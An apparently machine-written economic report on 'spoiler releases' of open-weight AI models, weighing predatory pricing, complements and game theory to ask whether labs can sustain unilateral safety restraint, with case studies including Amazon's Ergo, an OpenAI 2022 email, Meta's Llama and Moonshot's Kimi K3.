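# Spoiler releases and unilateral safety restraint: can a lab keep holding back when a rival gives the product away?

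## What is a spoiler release, and what does a restrained lab give up?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money mainly by selling access to large AI models. Training a model costs a great deal upfront, and a lab recovers that cost from its margin, the difference between what it charges customers and what it spends to serve them. Amazon earns its money from retail and renting out computers. On 1 December 2026 it published a model called Ergo with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. Amazon also runs Ergo for customers, charging $1 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $3 per million output tokens. Fried (2026) observed in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it, an advantage over companies that have only models to sell.

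Ergo is a substitute for the best paid models (good enough to replace them for a stated use) on some work and a poor one on other work. In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a public coding test, against 71.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 71.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a coding test that Amazon built from its own business tasks and kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4 and the other two scored 85.3 and 80.8. A lot of paid work is easy, though. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to end up with 95% of business queries. That is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, a free model can take away much of a lab's income without matching the lab's best product.

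A spoiler release is a release that benefits a firm mainly through the losses it causes competitors, rather than through revenue from the product. Restraint means that a lab withholds a capability, slows its development or pays for safeguards at its own expense, and it is unilateral when it does not depend on rivals doing the same. Spoiler releases matter for safety because they destroy the profit margin a lab uses to fund restraint.

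Ergo shows how a spoiler release could work, but it would be rash to call it one. Amazon told Fried that it saw a gap in the market for a capable open model from a trusted American company. Amazon also still sells Anthropic's models, so a collapse in Anthropic's sales would cost it money too. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, described hosting labs such as Anthropic as Amazon's main role in the industry for most of the ChatGPT era.

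### Cheap products that are not spoilers

A simple test, original to this report, is whether the release would still be worthwhile if competitors' profits stayed the same. If so, it isn't a spoiler, however much damage it does.

Ordinary price competition passes the test easily. A firm cuts its price to win customers, expecting to earn a thinner margin on more of them. Its rival may go bankrupt as a result, but the firm expects the price cut to be profitable even if the rival survives.

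Some people favour openness on principle and would want the weights published even if no company gained or lost money. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives the best short version of the case, which is that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property rather than something a company lends on its own terms. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published makes a more national argument, that open-source software gave American engineers a shared foundation of knowledge to build on. Over a hundred companies signed, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, so it's hard to know how much of the support is principled. Meta published its Llama models openly, then turned to a closed model called Spark late in 2025 (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). By August 2026 it was planning to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's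 *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, called the whole debate "extremely opportunistic", and included the closed labs, whose valuations open models threaten.

A spoiler release is hardest to distinguish from a follower's bid for users. A lab that trails the leader may give its model away at a loss because it wants developers to build on it. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied this motive using data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Their preliminary estimates suggest that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They explain the gap by what the owner learns when outside developers adapt the model. The owner uses that knowledge to improve the next model, which then draws more developers. On this account, a firm can lose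 money on a release for years without intending to harm anyone.

Jamison and Yu assume that owners choose openness to maximise their returns, and they infer the long-run value from whatever the short-run returns can't explain. They would therefore seem to count a wish to hurt rivals as part of that long-run value. Their result shows that a loss-making release needs some further motive, but not which one.

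### Complements and commodities

The standard account of why a firm would give away something valuable is *Strategy Letter V* (Spolsky, 2002), a former Microsoft product manager's essay on why large companies were paying for free software. It rests on the idea of a complement, a product that people buy more of when another product gets cheaper. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people need hotel rooms there and hotels can charge more, so a hotel owner would like flights to cost as little as possible. Spolsky calls the lowest price that sellers can sustain the "commodity price", which arises when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods. Commoditizing a product means pushing it into that condition, so that nobody can charge much above cost for it. Spolsky's rule is that smart companies try to commoditize the complements of what they sell.

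In the mid-1990s, for example, Netscape let private users have its browser free but charged companies for it. Microsoft sold Windows, the operating system on which most browsers ran, and gave its own browser, Internet Explorer, to everyone for free. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will pay at most $130 for an operating system and a browser together. While Netscape charges $40, Microsoft can get no more than $90 for Windows. Once the browser is free, Microsoft can charge up to $130. Over a million copies, Netscape loses $40 million in sales and Microsoft can collect up to $40 million more, from which it has to pay for writing Internet Explorer. Microsoft's gain depends on Windows having no good substitute. If another firm sold an equally good operating system, competition would hold down the price of Windows and the customers would keep the $40.

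Gwern's *Laws of Tech*, a long commentary on Spolsky's essay, quotes Jon Mittelhauser, a co-founder of Netscape, who recalled that the company was earning "a fair amount of browser revenue" until Microsoft's free product undercut the business. Microsoft also had reason to fear that if programs ran inside a browser, customers would stop caring which operating system they used, and Windows would become a commodity. This defensive motive fits the definition of a spoiler better than the extra $40 does, because Microsoft gained from Netscape's weakness even where it sold no additional copy of Windows.

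But a price of zero proves little about motive. Spolsky points out that Netscape itself had planned from the start to give away its browser in order to sell server software.

The strategy also fails when the firm has nothing scarce left to sell. Gwern's example is Stability AI, which paid for the Stable Diffusion image models and released them. Few customers wanted its hosted service. Specialised competitors, cheap cloud companies and hobbyists took the gains, and Stability's venture money ran out. Companies that sell advertising or chips, such as Facebook and Nvidia, can release models with much less risk to their business. Gwern quotes a description of Google's approach as making "a desert of profitability around you", which only works for a firm that still has a profitable business of its own.

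For AI models, the complements are chips and cloud computing, and a free model still needs plenty of both. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running even a reduced-precision version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Companies that sell chips or rent out computing therefore still get paid when the model is free.

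### What a spoiler can give away

Releasing a model's weights openly is the most drastic form of spoiler release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models have "no undo button" because people can copy and redistribute the file indefinitely and remove its built-in safeguards with a little further training. Even if the developer deletes its own copy, anyone who already has the file can keep using it.

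A firm can instead keep the weights and sell access below cost, running the model on its own computers. Solaiman and colleagues note that an operator can then monitor use, block individual users and shut down misuse. Nobody can do that reliably with a copy on someone else's computer. Selling below cost is also a continuing expense, which the firm can end at any time by raising the price or closing the service.

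When a lab publishes its training methods, competitors still have to find the chips and engineers to use them, so the effect comes more slowly than with weights. But it may matter more. Astral Codex Ten remarks that people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it", whereas a good training method helps a rival build the next one. The lab also can't withdraw a method once its competitors have read about it.

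The commercial damage from open weights fades as better models appear, because customers move on to them. In Amazon's held-out coding test, Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models (GPT-5.5 scored 55.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 40.8) but lost badly to the current one. A lab can therefore stay ahead of a free model in the market by releasing better ones. The danger doesn't fade in the same way, because a capability that helps someone break into computers is still harmful after a stronger model comes out.

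### What restraint costs

A lab that withholds a finished capability has already paid to develop it. For as long as it holds back, it gives up the margin on the sales it would have made and whatever it would have learned from customers using the product. On Jamison and Yu's account, that learning is much of what a release is worth. The lab can still release the product at any time if circumstances change.

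A lab that slows development loses time and money. Suppose the leader (the lab with the most capable model) is six months ahead of its nearest follower and pauses for three months while the follower carries on. The leader loses half its lead, which it can recover only by going faster later. It saves some spending during the pause, but it still has to pay salaries and make payments on data centres already built. Its later products are also delayed, so the pause can easily cost more than three months' sales.

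A lab that adds safeguards can still sell the product, but it earns less on it. It pays for testing before release and monitoring afterwards. It also turns away some honest customers, because a filter strict enough to stop bioterrorists will sometimes block biology students. Astral Codex Ten took how quickly Anthropic's Claude Fable balked at biology questions as a sign of how worried the company was about bioterrorism. A price war makes safeguards harder to afford. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a job that costs $6 to serve, and spends another $1 on safeguards. It keeps $3. If a cheap rival drives the price down to $6.50, the lab loses 50 cents on each job with the safeguards and makes 50 cents without them. The cost of the safeguards rises from a quarter of the lab's margin before safeguards to twice that margin.

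### When holding back is the best response

Whether a lab should accept these losses depends partly on what its rivals do, and such choices are usually analyzed with game theory. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the table below, two labs each decide whether to hold back a risky capability or release it. Each cell lists the lab's payoff first and its rival's second. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

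| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the lab gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If the rival releases, the lab gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. Releasing is therefore the lab's best response either way, and the same is true for the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both to release and get 1 each, even though both would get 3 if they held back.

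If the payoff for releasing alone falls from 4 to 2 for both players, perhaps because each lab fears an accident or counts the harm to others as its own loss, holding back becomes the best response to a rival that holds back. Releasing remains the best response to a rival that releases. There are now two equilibria, a good one in which both labs hold back and a bad one in which both release. Each lab's choice depends on how confident it is in the other, and with these numbers it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than one half.

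*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this second game a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 for each side if both cooperate, 2 for a lone defector, 1 each if both defect and nothing for a lone cooperator. With those payoffs, cooperating does as well as defecting, on average, if the other side has a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. The argument rests on the dangers of racing, including war and loss of control over the AI. It doesn't transfer neatly from states to companies, because a lab that releases something dangerous may bear only a small part of the harm, which pushes its payoffs back towards those of a prisoner's dilemma.

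Other researchers classify these situations differently. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a payoff matrix in which racing is always the best response does not reflect the two sides' real interests.

A bleaker possibility is that the players don't even want joint restraint. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 per round if both cut corners and 1 if both are careful. Only the risk that builds up over the whole race makes caution worthwhile. Two careful players finish with 59 each, while two careless players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so joint caution is better once the risk of disaster passes about 13%.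 Two labs that disagree about that risk may therefore disagree about whether joint restraint is better than both cutting corners.

A spoiler changes the game again because its payoffs differ from the restrained lab's. Suppose the lab has trust-dilemma payoffs, so it prefers to hold back if its rival does too. The rival gets the original 4 for releasing alone, since it gains from the lab's losses. It now releases whatever the lab does, and the lab's best response is to release as well. Mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium, even though the lab wanted it. This result depends on the zero in the table, which assumes that a lab holding back alone does worse than one that joins in. How much worse depends on what the withheld capability could still have earned with a free substitute on the market.

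## Why would a firm pay to destroy a rival's profits?

The spoiler's payoff of 4 in that game was an assumption. Training a model costs a lot and giving it away brings in little, so a real firm needs some other source of gain. It helps to write the firm's payoff as a sum, which is original to this report:

Payoff = R + C + P + X − K − H

R is direct revenue, such as fees for running the model. C is the extra profit on complements. P is the value of a better position relative to rivals in the technology itself. X is what the firm gains when rivals shrink, give up, stay out of the market or lose their funding. K is the cost of making and releasing the model, including any lost sales of the firm's own paid products. H is internalised harm, the part of the release's harm that the firm counts as its own loss.

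Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company spends $500 million on a model and publishes the weights. It earns $150 million from hosting the model, $200 million in profit from new cloud customers, and a better position worth $50 million. It also expects $20 million of harm to itself, perhaps through lawsuits. Without counting any benefit from weakening a competitor, the company loses $120 million. If that benefit is worth $200 million, the company comes out $80 million ahead, so it makes and publishes the model only because doing so hurts the competitor.

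### Who has the most to gain

A firm can gain from a rival's loss if it sells a complement to the rival's product, such as the computing needed to run it. In the previous section's example, a lab charges $10 for a job that costs $6 to serve. If the whole $6 pays for rented computing, a customer with $30 buys three jobs, so $18 goes to cloud companies and the lab keeps $12. If a free model does the work equally well, the same $30 buys five jobs and all of it goes to cloud companies, which is $12 more than before. If a quarter of that increase is profit, and the firm that released the model has a third of the cloud market, it gains $1 by destroying $12 of the lab's profit. The release can still be worthwhile because the firm's gain only has to cover its own costs, not the lab's loss.

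The cloud companies gain only if the customer wants more than three jobs. If three were enough, the customer would keep the $12.

A chip maker is better placed than a cloud company to profit from a free model, because every host needs chips, whichever one wins the customer. If the chip maker has few competitors, it can also raise its prices, as Microsoft could with Windows. A cloud company gets only its share of the new business, and if it resells the labs' paid models, it also loses income from those sales.

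An advertising platform such as Meta mostly uses AI to improve products it already runs, so it gives up few sales when it opens a model, and its K is small. Jamison and Yu quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found a pattern in major model releases that fits this reasoning. Other things being equal, the largest technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other for-profit firms. Developers were also less likely to open a model that was far ahead of existing open ones. Each 10-point lead on a 100-point benchmark was associated with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the chance that the model would be opened. That makes sense if a firm could earn more from a better model by keeping it closed.

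Habibi's own explanation, however, is that a firm opens a model so that outsiders will improve it, and then uses the improved technology in its own applications. This doesn't involve hurting anyone. The incentive is strongest for a firm that owns a sizeable share of the applications, but not most of them, because a small firm would rather have the revenue now and a dominant one can make most of the improvements itself.

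For a follower, P may be the largest term, because the follower is far behind and its model wouldn't earn much if it stayed closed. For a state, several terms could be large at once. It can count benefits to all of its country's firms, and it may value a foreign lab's losses for strategic reasons. It can also afford to lose money for longer than most companies. H should be larger for a state than for a company, since a government has to deal with harm to its own citizens, but it may not care much about harm abroad.

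### Opening a model to catch up

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, modelled the follower's decision as a race in scientific progress. Lab i starts at position dᵢ. If it opens its model it moves up by δᵢ, the community gain, because outsiders fix bugs and extend the model, and a better reputation helps with recruitment. Each rival j also moves up, by a spillover Δᵢⱼ, because it can study the model and build on it. Once every lab has chosen, lab i stands at

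μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

where a is 1 for a lab that opens and 0 for one that stays closed, and the sum runs over the other labs. The race is winner-takes-all, so a lab cares about its distance from the best rival and not about its own progress as such. Its payoff is

uᵢ = μᵢ − max μⱼ

where the maximum again runs over the other labs. The payoff is positive for a sole leader and negative for anyone behind.

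Corollary 2 of the paper concerns a world in which every lab is closed. Lab i gains by being the first to open if

δᵢ > max(dⱼ + Δᵢⱼ) − max dⱼ

The right-hand side is how far the release moves the front-running rival forward, allowing for the possibility that a different rival takes over the front. (The paper's condition also allows equality, where the lab is indifferent.)

Suppose three labs stand at 10, 9 and 4. If the last lab opens, it gains 2 and each rival gains 1. That puts it at 6 and the leader at 11, which narrows the gap between them from 6 to 5, so the lab opens.

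The leader would also gain 2 by opening, but the second lab would gain 3. That would erase the leader's current lead of 1 and leave both labs at 12, so the leader stays closed. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude more generally that labs far behind have more reason to open, because the leaders learn little from the models those labs release.

The last lab's release doesn't hurt anyone in this example. The leader was 1 ahead of the second lab before the release and is still 1 ahead after it, at 11 against 10. The model has no prices, customers or profits, so no lab can lose money. It can explain a release made to catch up, but not one made to destroy a rival's profits.

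The model could be extended to cover margins by letting a spillover be negative, an extension original to this report. Suppose the free model costs the two leading labs so many customers that they cut their research, and each ends up 1 lower despite what it learned from the release. The last lab is then 5 behind instead of 6, even if it gained nothing from the community. That would be a spoiler release, but it works only if lost revenue slows the leaders' research.

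### Cutting off a rival's funding

Economists have studied the X term mainly as predatory pricing. In the traditional story, a rich firm sells below cost until a poorer rival goes bankrupt, then raises its prices. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, in *Predatory Pricing*, recount John McGee's 1958 objections to this story. He argued that a large firm loses more from a price cut than its small rival does, because it sells more. The rival can borrow enough to survive if it is efficient. If it fails, somebody can buy its plant cheaply and reopen it.

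Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, gave a reason to doubt that the rival can always borrow. Investors worry that managers will waste their money, so they commit to ending the funding if results are poor. This gives managers a reason to work hard, but it also gives competitors a reason to make the results poor. Investors can reduce that temptation by being more lenient, but managers then have less reason to work hard, so the best contract is a compromise between motivating managers and deterring competitors.

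Bolton and colleagues argue that investors can't simply promise to keep paying during a price war, because they often can't tell whether losses come from a competitor's tactics or from bad management. Even an investor who could tell would have trouble proving it in court.

One example is a cable television company that tried to enter the market in Sacramento, California. It had $6 million, enough to build a network past 5,000 homes, and hoped to expand across a market of 400,000. The existing monopoly cut its prices sharply. The entrant signed up 170 of those first 5,000 homes, but needed 25 to 30% of them to break even. It stopped expanding after eight months and later abandoned nearly $5 million of investment. The monopoly had spent only about $1 million on its campaign, and in an internal memo it wrote of sending a message to the entrant's bankers. Credit was also getting tighter at the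 time, so the price cuts may not have been the only reason the entrant failed. The entrant sued and settled for $12 million.

An AI lab that raises money in rounds on the strength of its growing revenue looks vulnerable to the same tactic. A free model could slow that growth and make the next round smaller or more expensive, even if the lab had the better product. But the comparison with Sacramento is imperfect, because a major open release is public and the lab's investors will know why its sales have fallen. If they still withdraw, it is probably because they reasonably expect more free models to reduce future profits, not because they have been misled.

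### Would the release pay if the rival survived?

A release can bankrupt a rival even if no one intended it to. In *An Economic Definition of Predation* (1981), Ordover and Willig proposed a test that doesn't require knowing what managers intended. A firm's action is predatory if an alternative less harmful to the rival would be more profitable as long as the rival could still compete, and only the rival's exit makes up the difference.

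In their example, a firm earns 110 from an action that drives out its rival. If the rival had remained viable, the same action would have earned 100 and a gentler one 105, so the firm sacrificed 5 to get rid of its rival. If the gentler action would have earned only 95, the rival still goes under and the firm still earns 110, but the action counts as ordinary competition because it would have been the more profitable choice even if the rival had remained viable.

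The cloud company at the start of this section fails the test if its $200 million gain requires the competitor to exit. If the competitor remained viable, making and publishing the model would leave the company $120 million worse off than never making it.

Ordover and Willig argued that a new product can be predatory too, and can be a stronger threat than a low price. A rival facing a price cut may hold on, hoping the other firm will give up, but a firm that has already paid for research and development has much less reason to back down. Open weights strengthen the threat further because the firm can't take the model back even if it wants to.

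*Debunking Predatory Innovation*, a reply to Ordover and Willig's article, called their economic model "flawed in theory and unworkable in practice". It warned that any rule against predatory innovation has to avoid discouraging genuine innovation. That practical worry seems right for AI, because nobody knows in advance how popular an AI model will be, and a firm that loses money on one can plausibly say it expected to do better. Ordover and Willig accept that as a defence.

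The definition also leaves out actions that only keep new competitors from entering. This is a large omission for AI, because most of the damage from a free model might come from investors deciding not to fund the next lab.

### Getting the money back

A firm that loses money to hurt a rival normally has to earn it back later, which economists call recoupment. Kaplow (2018), in *Recoupment and Predatory Pricing Analysis*, sets out the condition for predation to pay:

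months of predation × monthly profit sacrificed < weight × monthly profit gained afterwards

The firm compares the profit it sacrifices now with the extra profit it expects if the rival leaves, measuring both against what it would have earned by competing normally. The later gain counts for more if it is likely to last, and for less if success is uncertain or a long way off. Suppose a firm sacrifices $10 million a month for a year and, if the rival leaves, earns an extra $5 million a month for three years. Success would bring in $180 million, but with a 50% chance of success the expected gain is only $90 million, which doesn't cover the $120 million sacrifice.

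Open weights make it harder for a firm to recoup its losses. The firm can't publish a model, wait for its rivals to collapse and then start charging for it, because anyone with a copy can keep offering it cheaply. It could charge for a later, closed model, but that model would have to be enough of an improvement for people to switch from the free one. If a higher price later were the only possible return, publishing weights to drive out a rival would usually be a bad investment.

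A complement changes this because the firm earns its return immediately. If the free model brings in an extra $11 million a month from computing, the firm in the example is $1 million a month ahead from the start. It doesn't need to raise the price later or force the rival to close. A rival with patient investors might outlast an ordinary predator, which has to stop eventually, but a firm with a profitable complement can keep releasing models as long as the complement brings in enough to cover the losses.

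Such a firm would usually pass Ordover and Willig's test, which lowers the minimum acceptable price of a product by the profit it generates on complements. Suppose a cloud company charges $1 for model access that costs it $1.50 to supply, and each sale also brings in 80 cents of profit on data storage. The minimum price falls to 70 cents, so $1 is acceptable even though it is below cost.

A release can therefore be a spoiler without being predatory in their sense. In the earlier example, the cloud companies' extra $12 came entirely from the lab's margin. The release was a spoiler because the cloud companies would have gained nothing if the lab's profits had stayed the same. But they would keep the $12 even if the lab matched the lower price and stayed in business. If the free model mainly attracted people who had never paid for AI, the extra computing sales would cost the lab nothing, and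 the release would not be a spoiler.

### Learning from users

Kaplow notes that it is difficult to use recoupment to detect predation, because a firm that sells cheaply for innocent reasons, such as to promote a product or to learn how to make it better, also loses money now and expects to earn it back later.

Jamison and Yu offer an innocent explanation of this kind for open models, which is that owners learn from the developers who adapt them. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They measured adoption by counting the developers building on each model every month. They also scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six scores, including ones for the licence, the disclosure of training data and how easily others could adapt the model. All the models had downloadable weights, so the study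 compares more open models with less open ones and doesn't cover closed models.

More openness was associated with more adoption, but the benefit shrank as model quality rose. On the quality scale, which also runs from 0 to 1, the estimates imply that the benefit disappears at about 0.43. The sample's median quality was 0.17 and its maximum was 0.58. Across 62 pairs of successive models, an extra hundred developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of the owner's next model. That rise is large relative to the median, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

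To get from adoption to motives, Jamison and Yu assumed that each owner increased openness until a little more would cost as much as it brought in. At that point,

marginal cost = short-term benefit + long-term benefit

The short-term benefit comes from having more users now, and the long-term benefit comes from the better model those users help to produce. The estimated coefficient on the short-term benefit was 0.03 (standard error 0.016), which is hard to distinguish from zero. The coefficient on the long-term benefit was 1,724 (standard error 209). The two coefficients are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly, but both are used to estimate that short-term benefits cover less than half of the cost. When Jamison and Yu estimated returns for each owner separately, only Qwen had a clearly positive short-term return.

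These figures need considerable caution because Jamison and Yu had no direct data on what openness costs. They assumed a short-term coefficient of 2.5, worked out which costs best fitted the owners' choices, and used those costs to estimate the coefficient again. The new estimate was about eighty times smaller than the assumed value. Repeating the procedure until the assumed and estimated coefficients agreed was numerically unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 changed the estimates enormously, although the long-term part remained larger. They also acknowledge that the short-term and long-term measures are nearly scaled versions of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

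Even if the long-term part is as large as the study estimates, learning and spoiling could each explain it. If closed labs kept all their profits, a firm that learns from outside developers would still benefit, so its gain belongs in P, while a spoiler's gain would vanish. The study can't separate the two because closed models enter it only through an "outside option", which lumps together everything developers might do instead of building on one of the open models. It also doesn't measure how much revenue a release cost OpenAI or Anthropic. An owner who wanted to pull developers away from closed labs would want high adoption, as would one who wanted to learn from those developers, so the two would look much alike in these data.

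Learning may not fully explain why firms open their models. A firm sees far more of how people use a model it hosts than of how they use a downloaded copy, so if it mainly wanted to learn, it could offer cheap hosted access. Jamison and Yu would answer that developers often publish the data and methods they use to adapt open models, and that they find faults the owner missed. The spoiler explanation does not easily account for labs that open their models but have little else to sell, since they have no complement to profit from.

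A firm may well have both motives for the same release. Adoption figures alone won't distinguish between them, so it would help to know what the firm expected to gain when it approved the spending. Ordover and Willig thought a firm's own investment plans might be the most useful evidence of this.

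## Which AI releases were spoilers, and how far have they cut margins?

On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board in an email that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, "before Stability or someone else does". He expected the release to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and said it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the email, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk v. Altman.

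The gain Altman described belongs in X because it comes from keeping out companies that investors haven't funded yet, a case that Ordover and Willig's definition of predation omits. The cost would have been small, because GPT-3 was more than two years old. But the quoted passage mentions neither costs nor other benefits, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would have dropped the idea if new rivals could still have raised money.

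Other messages suggest the remark was more than an aside. In texts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worried that its open-source effort was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, counted "reducing competition" among the benefits, but also wanted to set standards for a growing group of developers. She objected to rushing a model out within weeks just because Stability was about to openly release a similar one. In another exchange that October, Altman thought OpenAI had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors.

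OpenAI doesn't seem to have carried out the plan, so the best-documented spoiler in AI was probably never released. The timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 and includes nothing from OpenAI until gpt-oss in August 2025.

### Meta, Nvidia and gpt-oss

The evidence on Meta's motives is much weaker. Zuckerberg said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, which explains why opening Llama cost the company little, but not what it hoped to gain. Meta may have wanted to recruit researchers, who like to publish their work. In a January 2016 email about OpenAI, quoted in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes".

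The early Llama models would also have made poor spoilers. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into a score on which Llama 2 got 39.9 and OpenAI's cheap GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. Open models didn't close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

Meta's later retreat from openness is more informative about its motives. Meta seems to have stopped opening its models because it finally had one worth keeping to itself. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the closed Muse Spark scored 155 in April 2026, while the best open model in Epoch's data at the time scored 150. This fits Habibi's finding that developers tend to keep a model closed when it is well ahead of the open ones. Other motives explain the retreat less well. If Meta had opened its models mainly out of conviction, it would have had no obvious reason to stop, and if it had mainly wanted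 to hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, it had more reason to continue, because those companies had far more revenue to lose by then.

Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and, according to Lambert, much of their training data. More use of AI increases demand for chips, so Nvidia can gain from these models without anyone losing. It is less clear that Nvidia would gain from weakening the closed labs, which spend heavily on computing. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Some of that will go to other chip makers, but lower margins may well leave the labs with less to spend on chips.

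OpenAI's gpt-oss looks like the 2022 plan carried out three years late. OpenAI gave away a modest model while it had much better ones to sell. The larger version of gpt-oss scored 141 on Epoch's index. Alibaba's open Qwen3 had reached 146 eleven days earlier, and OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored 150 two days later. So gpt-oss put little of OpenAI's revenue at risk, but it was also unlikely to take many customers from Anthropic or Google. It might have discouraged new American open-model companies, as Altman had hoped in 2022. OpenAI could equally have wanted goodwill from developers, or an American alternative to the Chinese models, and we can't tell which from the old email.

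### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects reported that the model ranked third on one widely used index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max, and cost less than either. K3 was a far better substitute for the closed labs' products than Llama 2 or gpt-oss had been.

Moonshot's release is harder to explain as spoiling, because the company mainly sells access to its own models and has no large chip or cloud business that would profit. A shortage of computing power gives it a more ordinary reason to publish the weights, since American export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy. If Moonshot can't serve everyone who wants its model, it loses few sales by publishing the weights, and the model can still spread because other companies can run it on their own computers.

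A government that wanted American labs to earn less might reward a release that wouldn't pay for itself. The state would then be the spoiler, even if Moonshot cared only about its own growth. The model's high ranking and low price are not evidence of such a reward. Moonshot also began selling the model before it published the weights, which made it the only seller for a short period. A company interested in revenue would want that period, while a pure spoiler would not need it.

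### Does a spoiler have to be open?

Meta's Muse Ember is closed, but it is so cheap that it can still take customers from other labs. Whether it is a spoiler depends on what it costs to run, because a small, efficient model may be profitable even at that price.

A firm that keeps its model closed can also raise the price later, which open weights make difficult. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. They found two heavily used models whose developers launched them at promotional prices and charged more once customers had adopted them. These were Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from a Chinese lab that publishes its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put DeepSeek's increase at 2.3 to 4.6 times the old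 price for output.

The DeepSeek case suggests that a developer can sometimes raise its price even after publishing a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues found that where outside companies host the same weights, the developer typically charged 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host. Some customers evidently stay with the original developer, perhaps because they trust its service or haven't looked elsewhere. This evidence doesn't show that Google or DeepSeek wanted to hurt anyone.

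### How far behind the free models are

A free model can only take business that it is good enough to do. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, compared with its earlier estimate of three.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag separately for each major release. It counts back from the date the weights came out to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of many benchmarks.

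| Open model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag keeps growing until the next open release. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177.

The first figure in the table is probably too low. The 71 days go back to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, when Raschka's series begins, so the series would miss any earlier match. SemiAnalysis, using other benchmarks, found that open models didn't match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

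The choice of tests matters even more. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not. Similarly, Ergo matched the closed models on public tests but was well behind them on Amazon's own held-out coding test. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

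Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones and that the length of task closed models can complete doubled every 5.5 months. These estimates imply that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). A leading lab faces no free competition on tasks too long for open models, and this range shifts to longer tasks with each new model.

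### Prices

Open models cost much less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Mozilla put the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's price in one comparison and 30% of Claude Fable 5's in another. Both comparisons use list prices and benchmark scores, and Mozilla found larger differences in some kinds of work. On a test of professional tasks, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual formula means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

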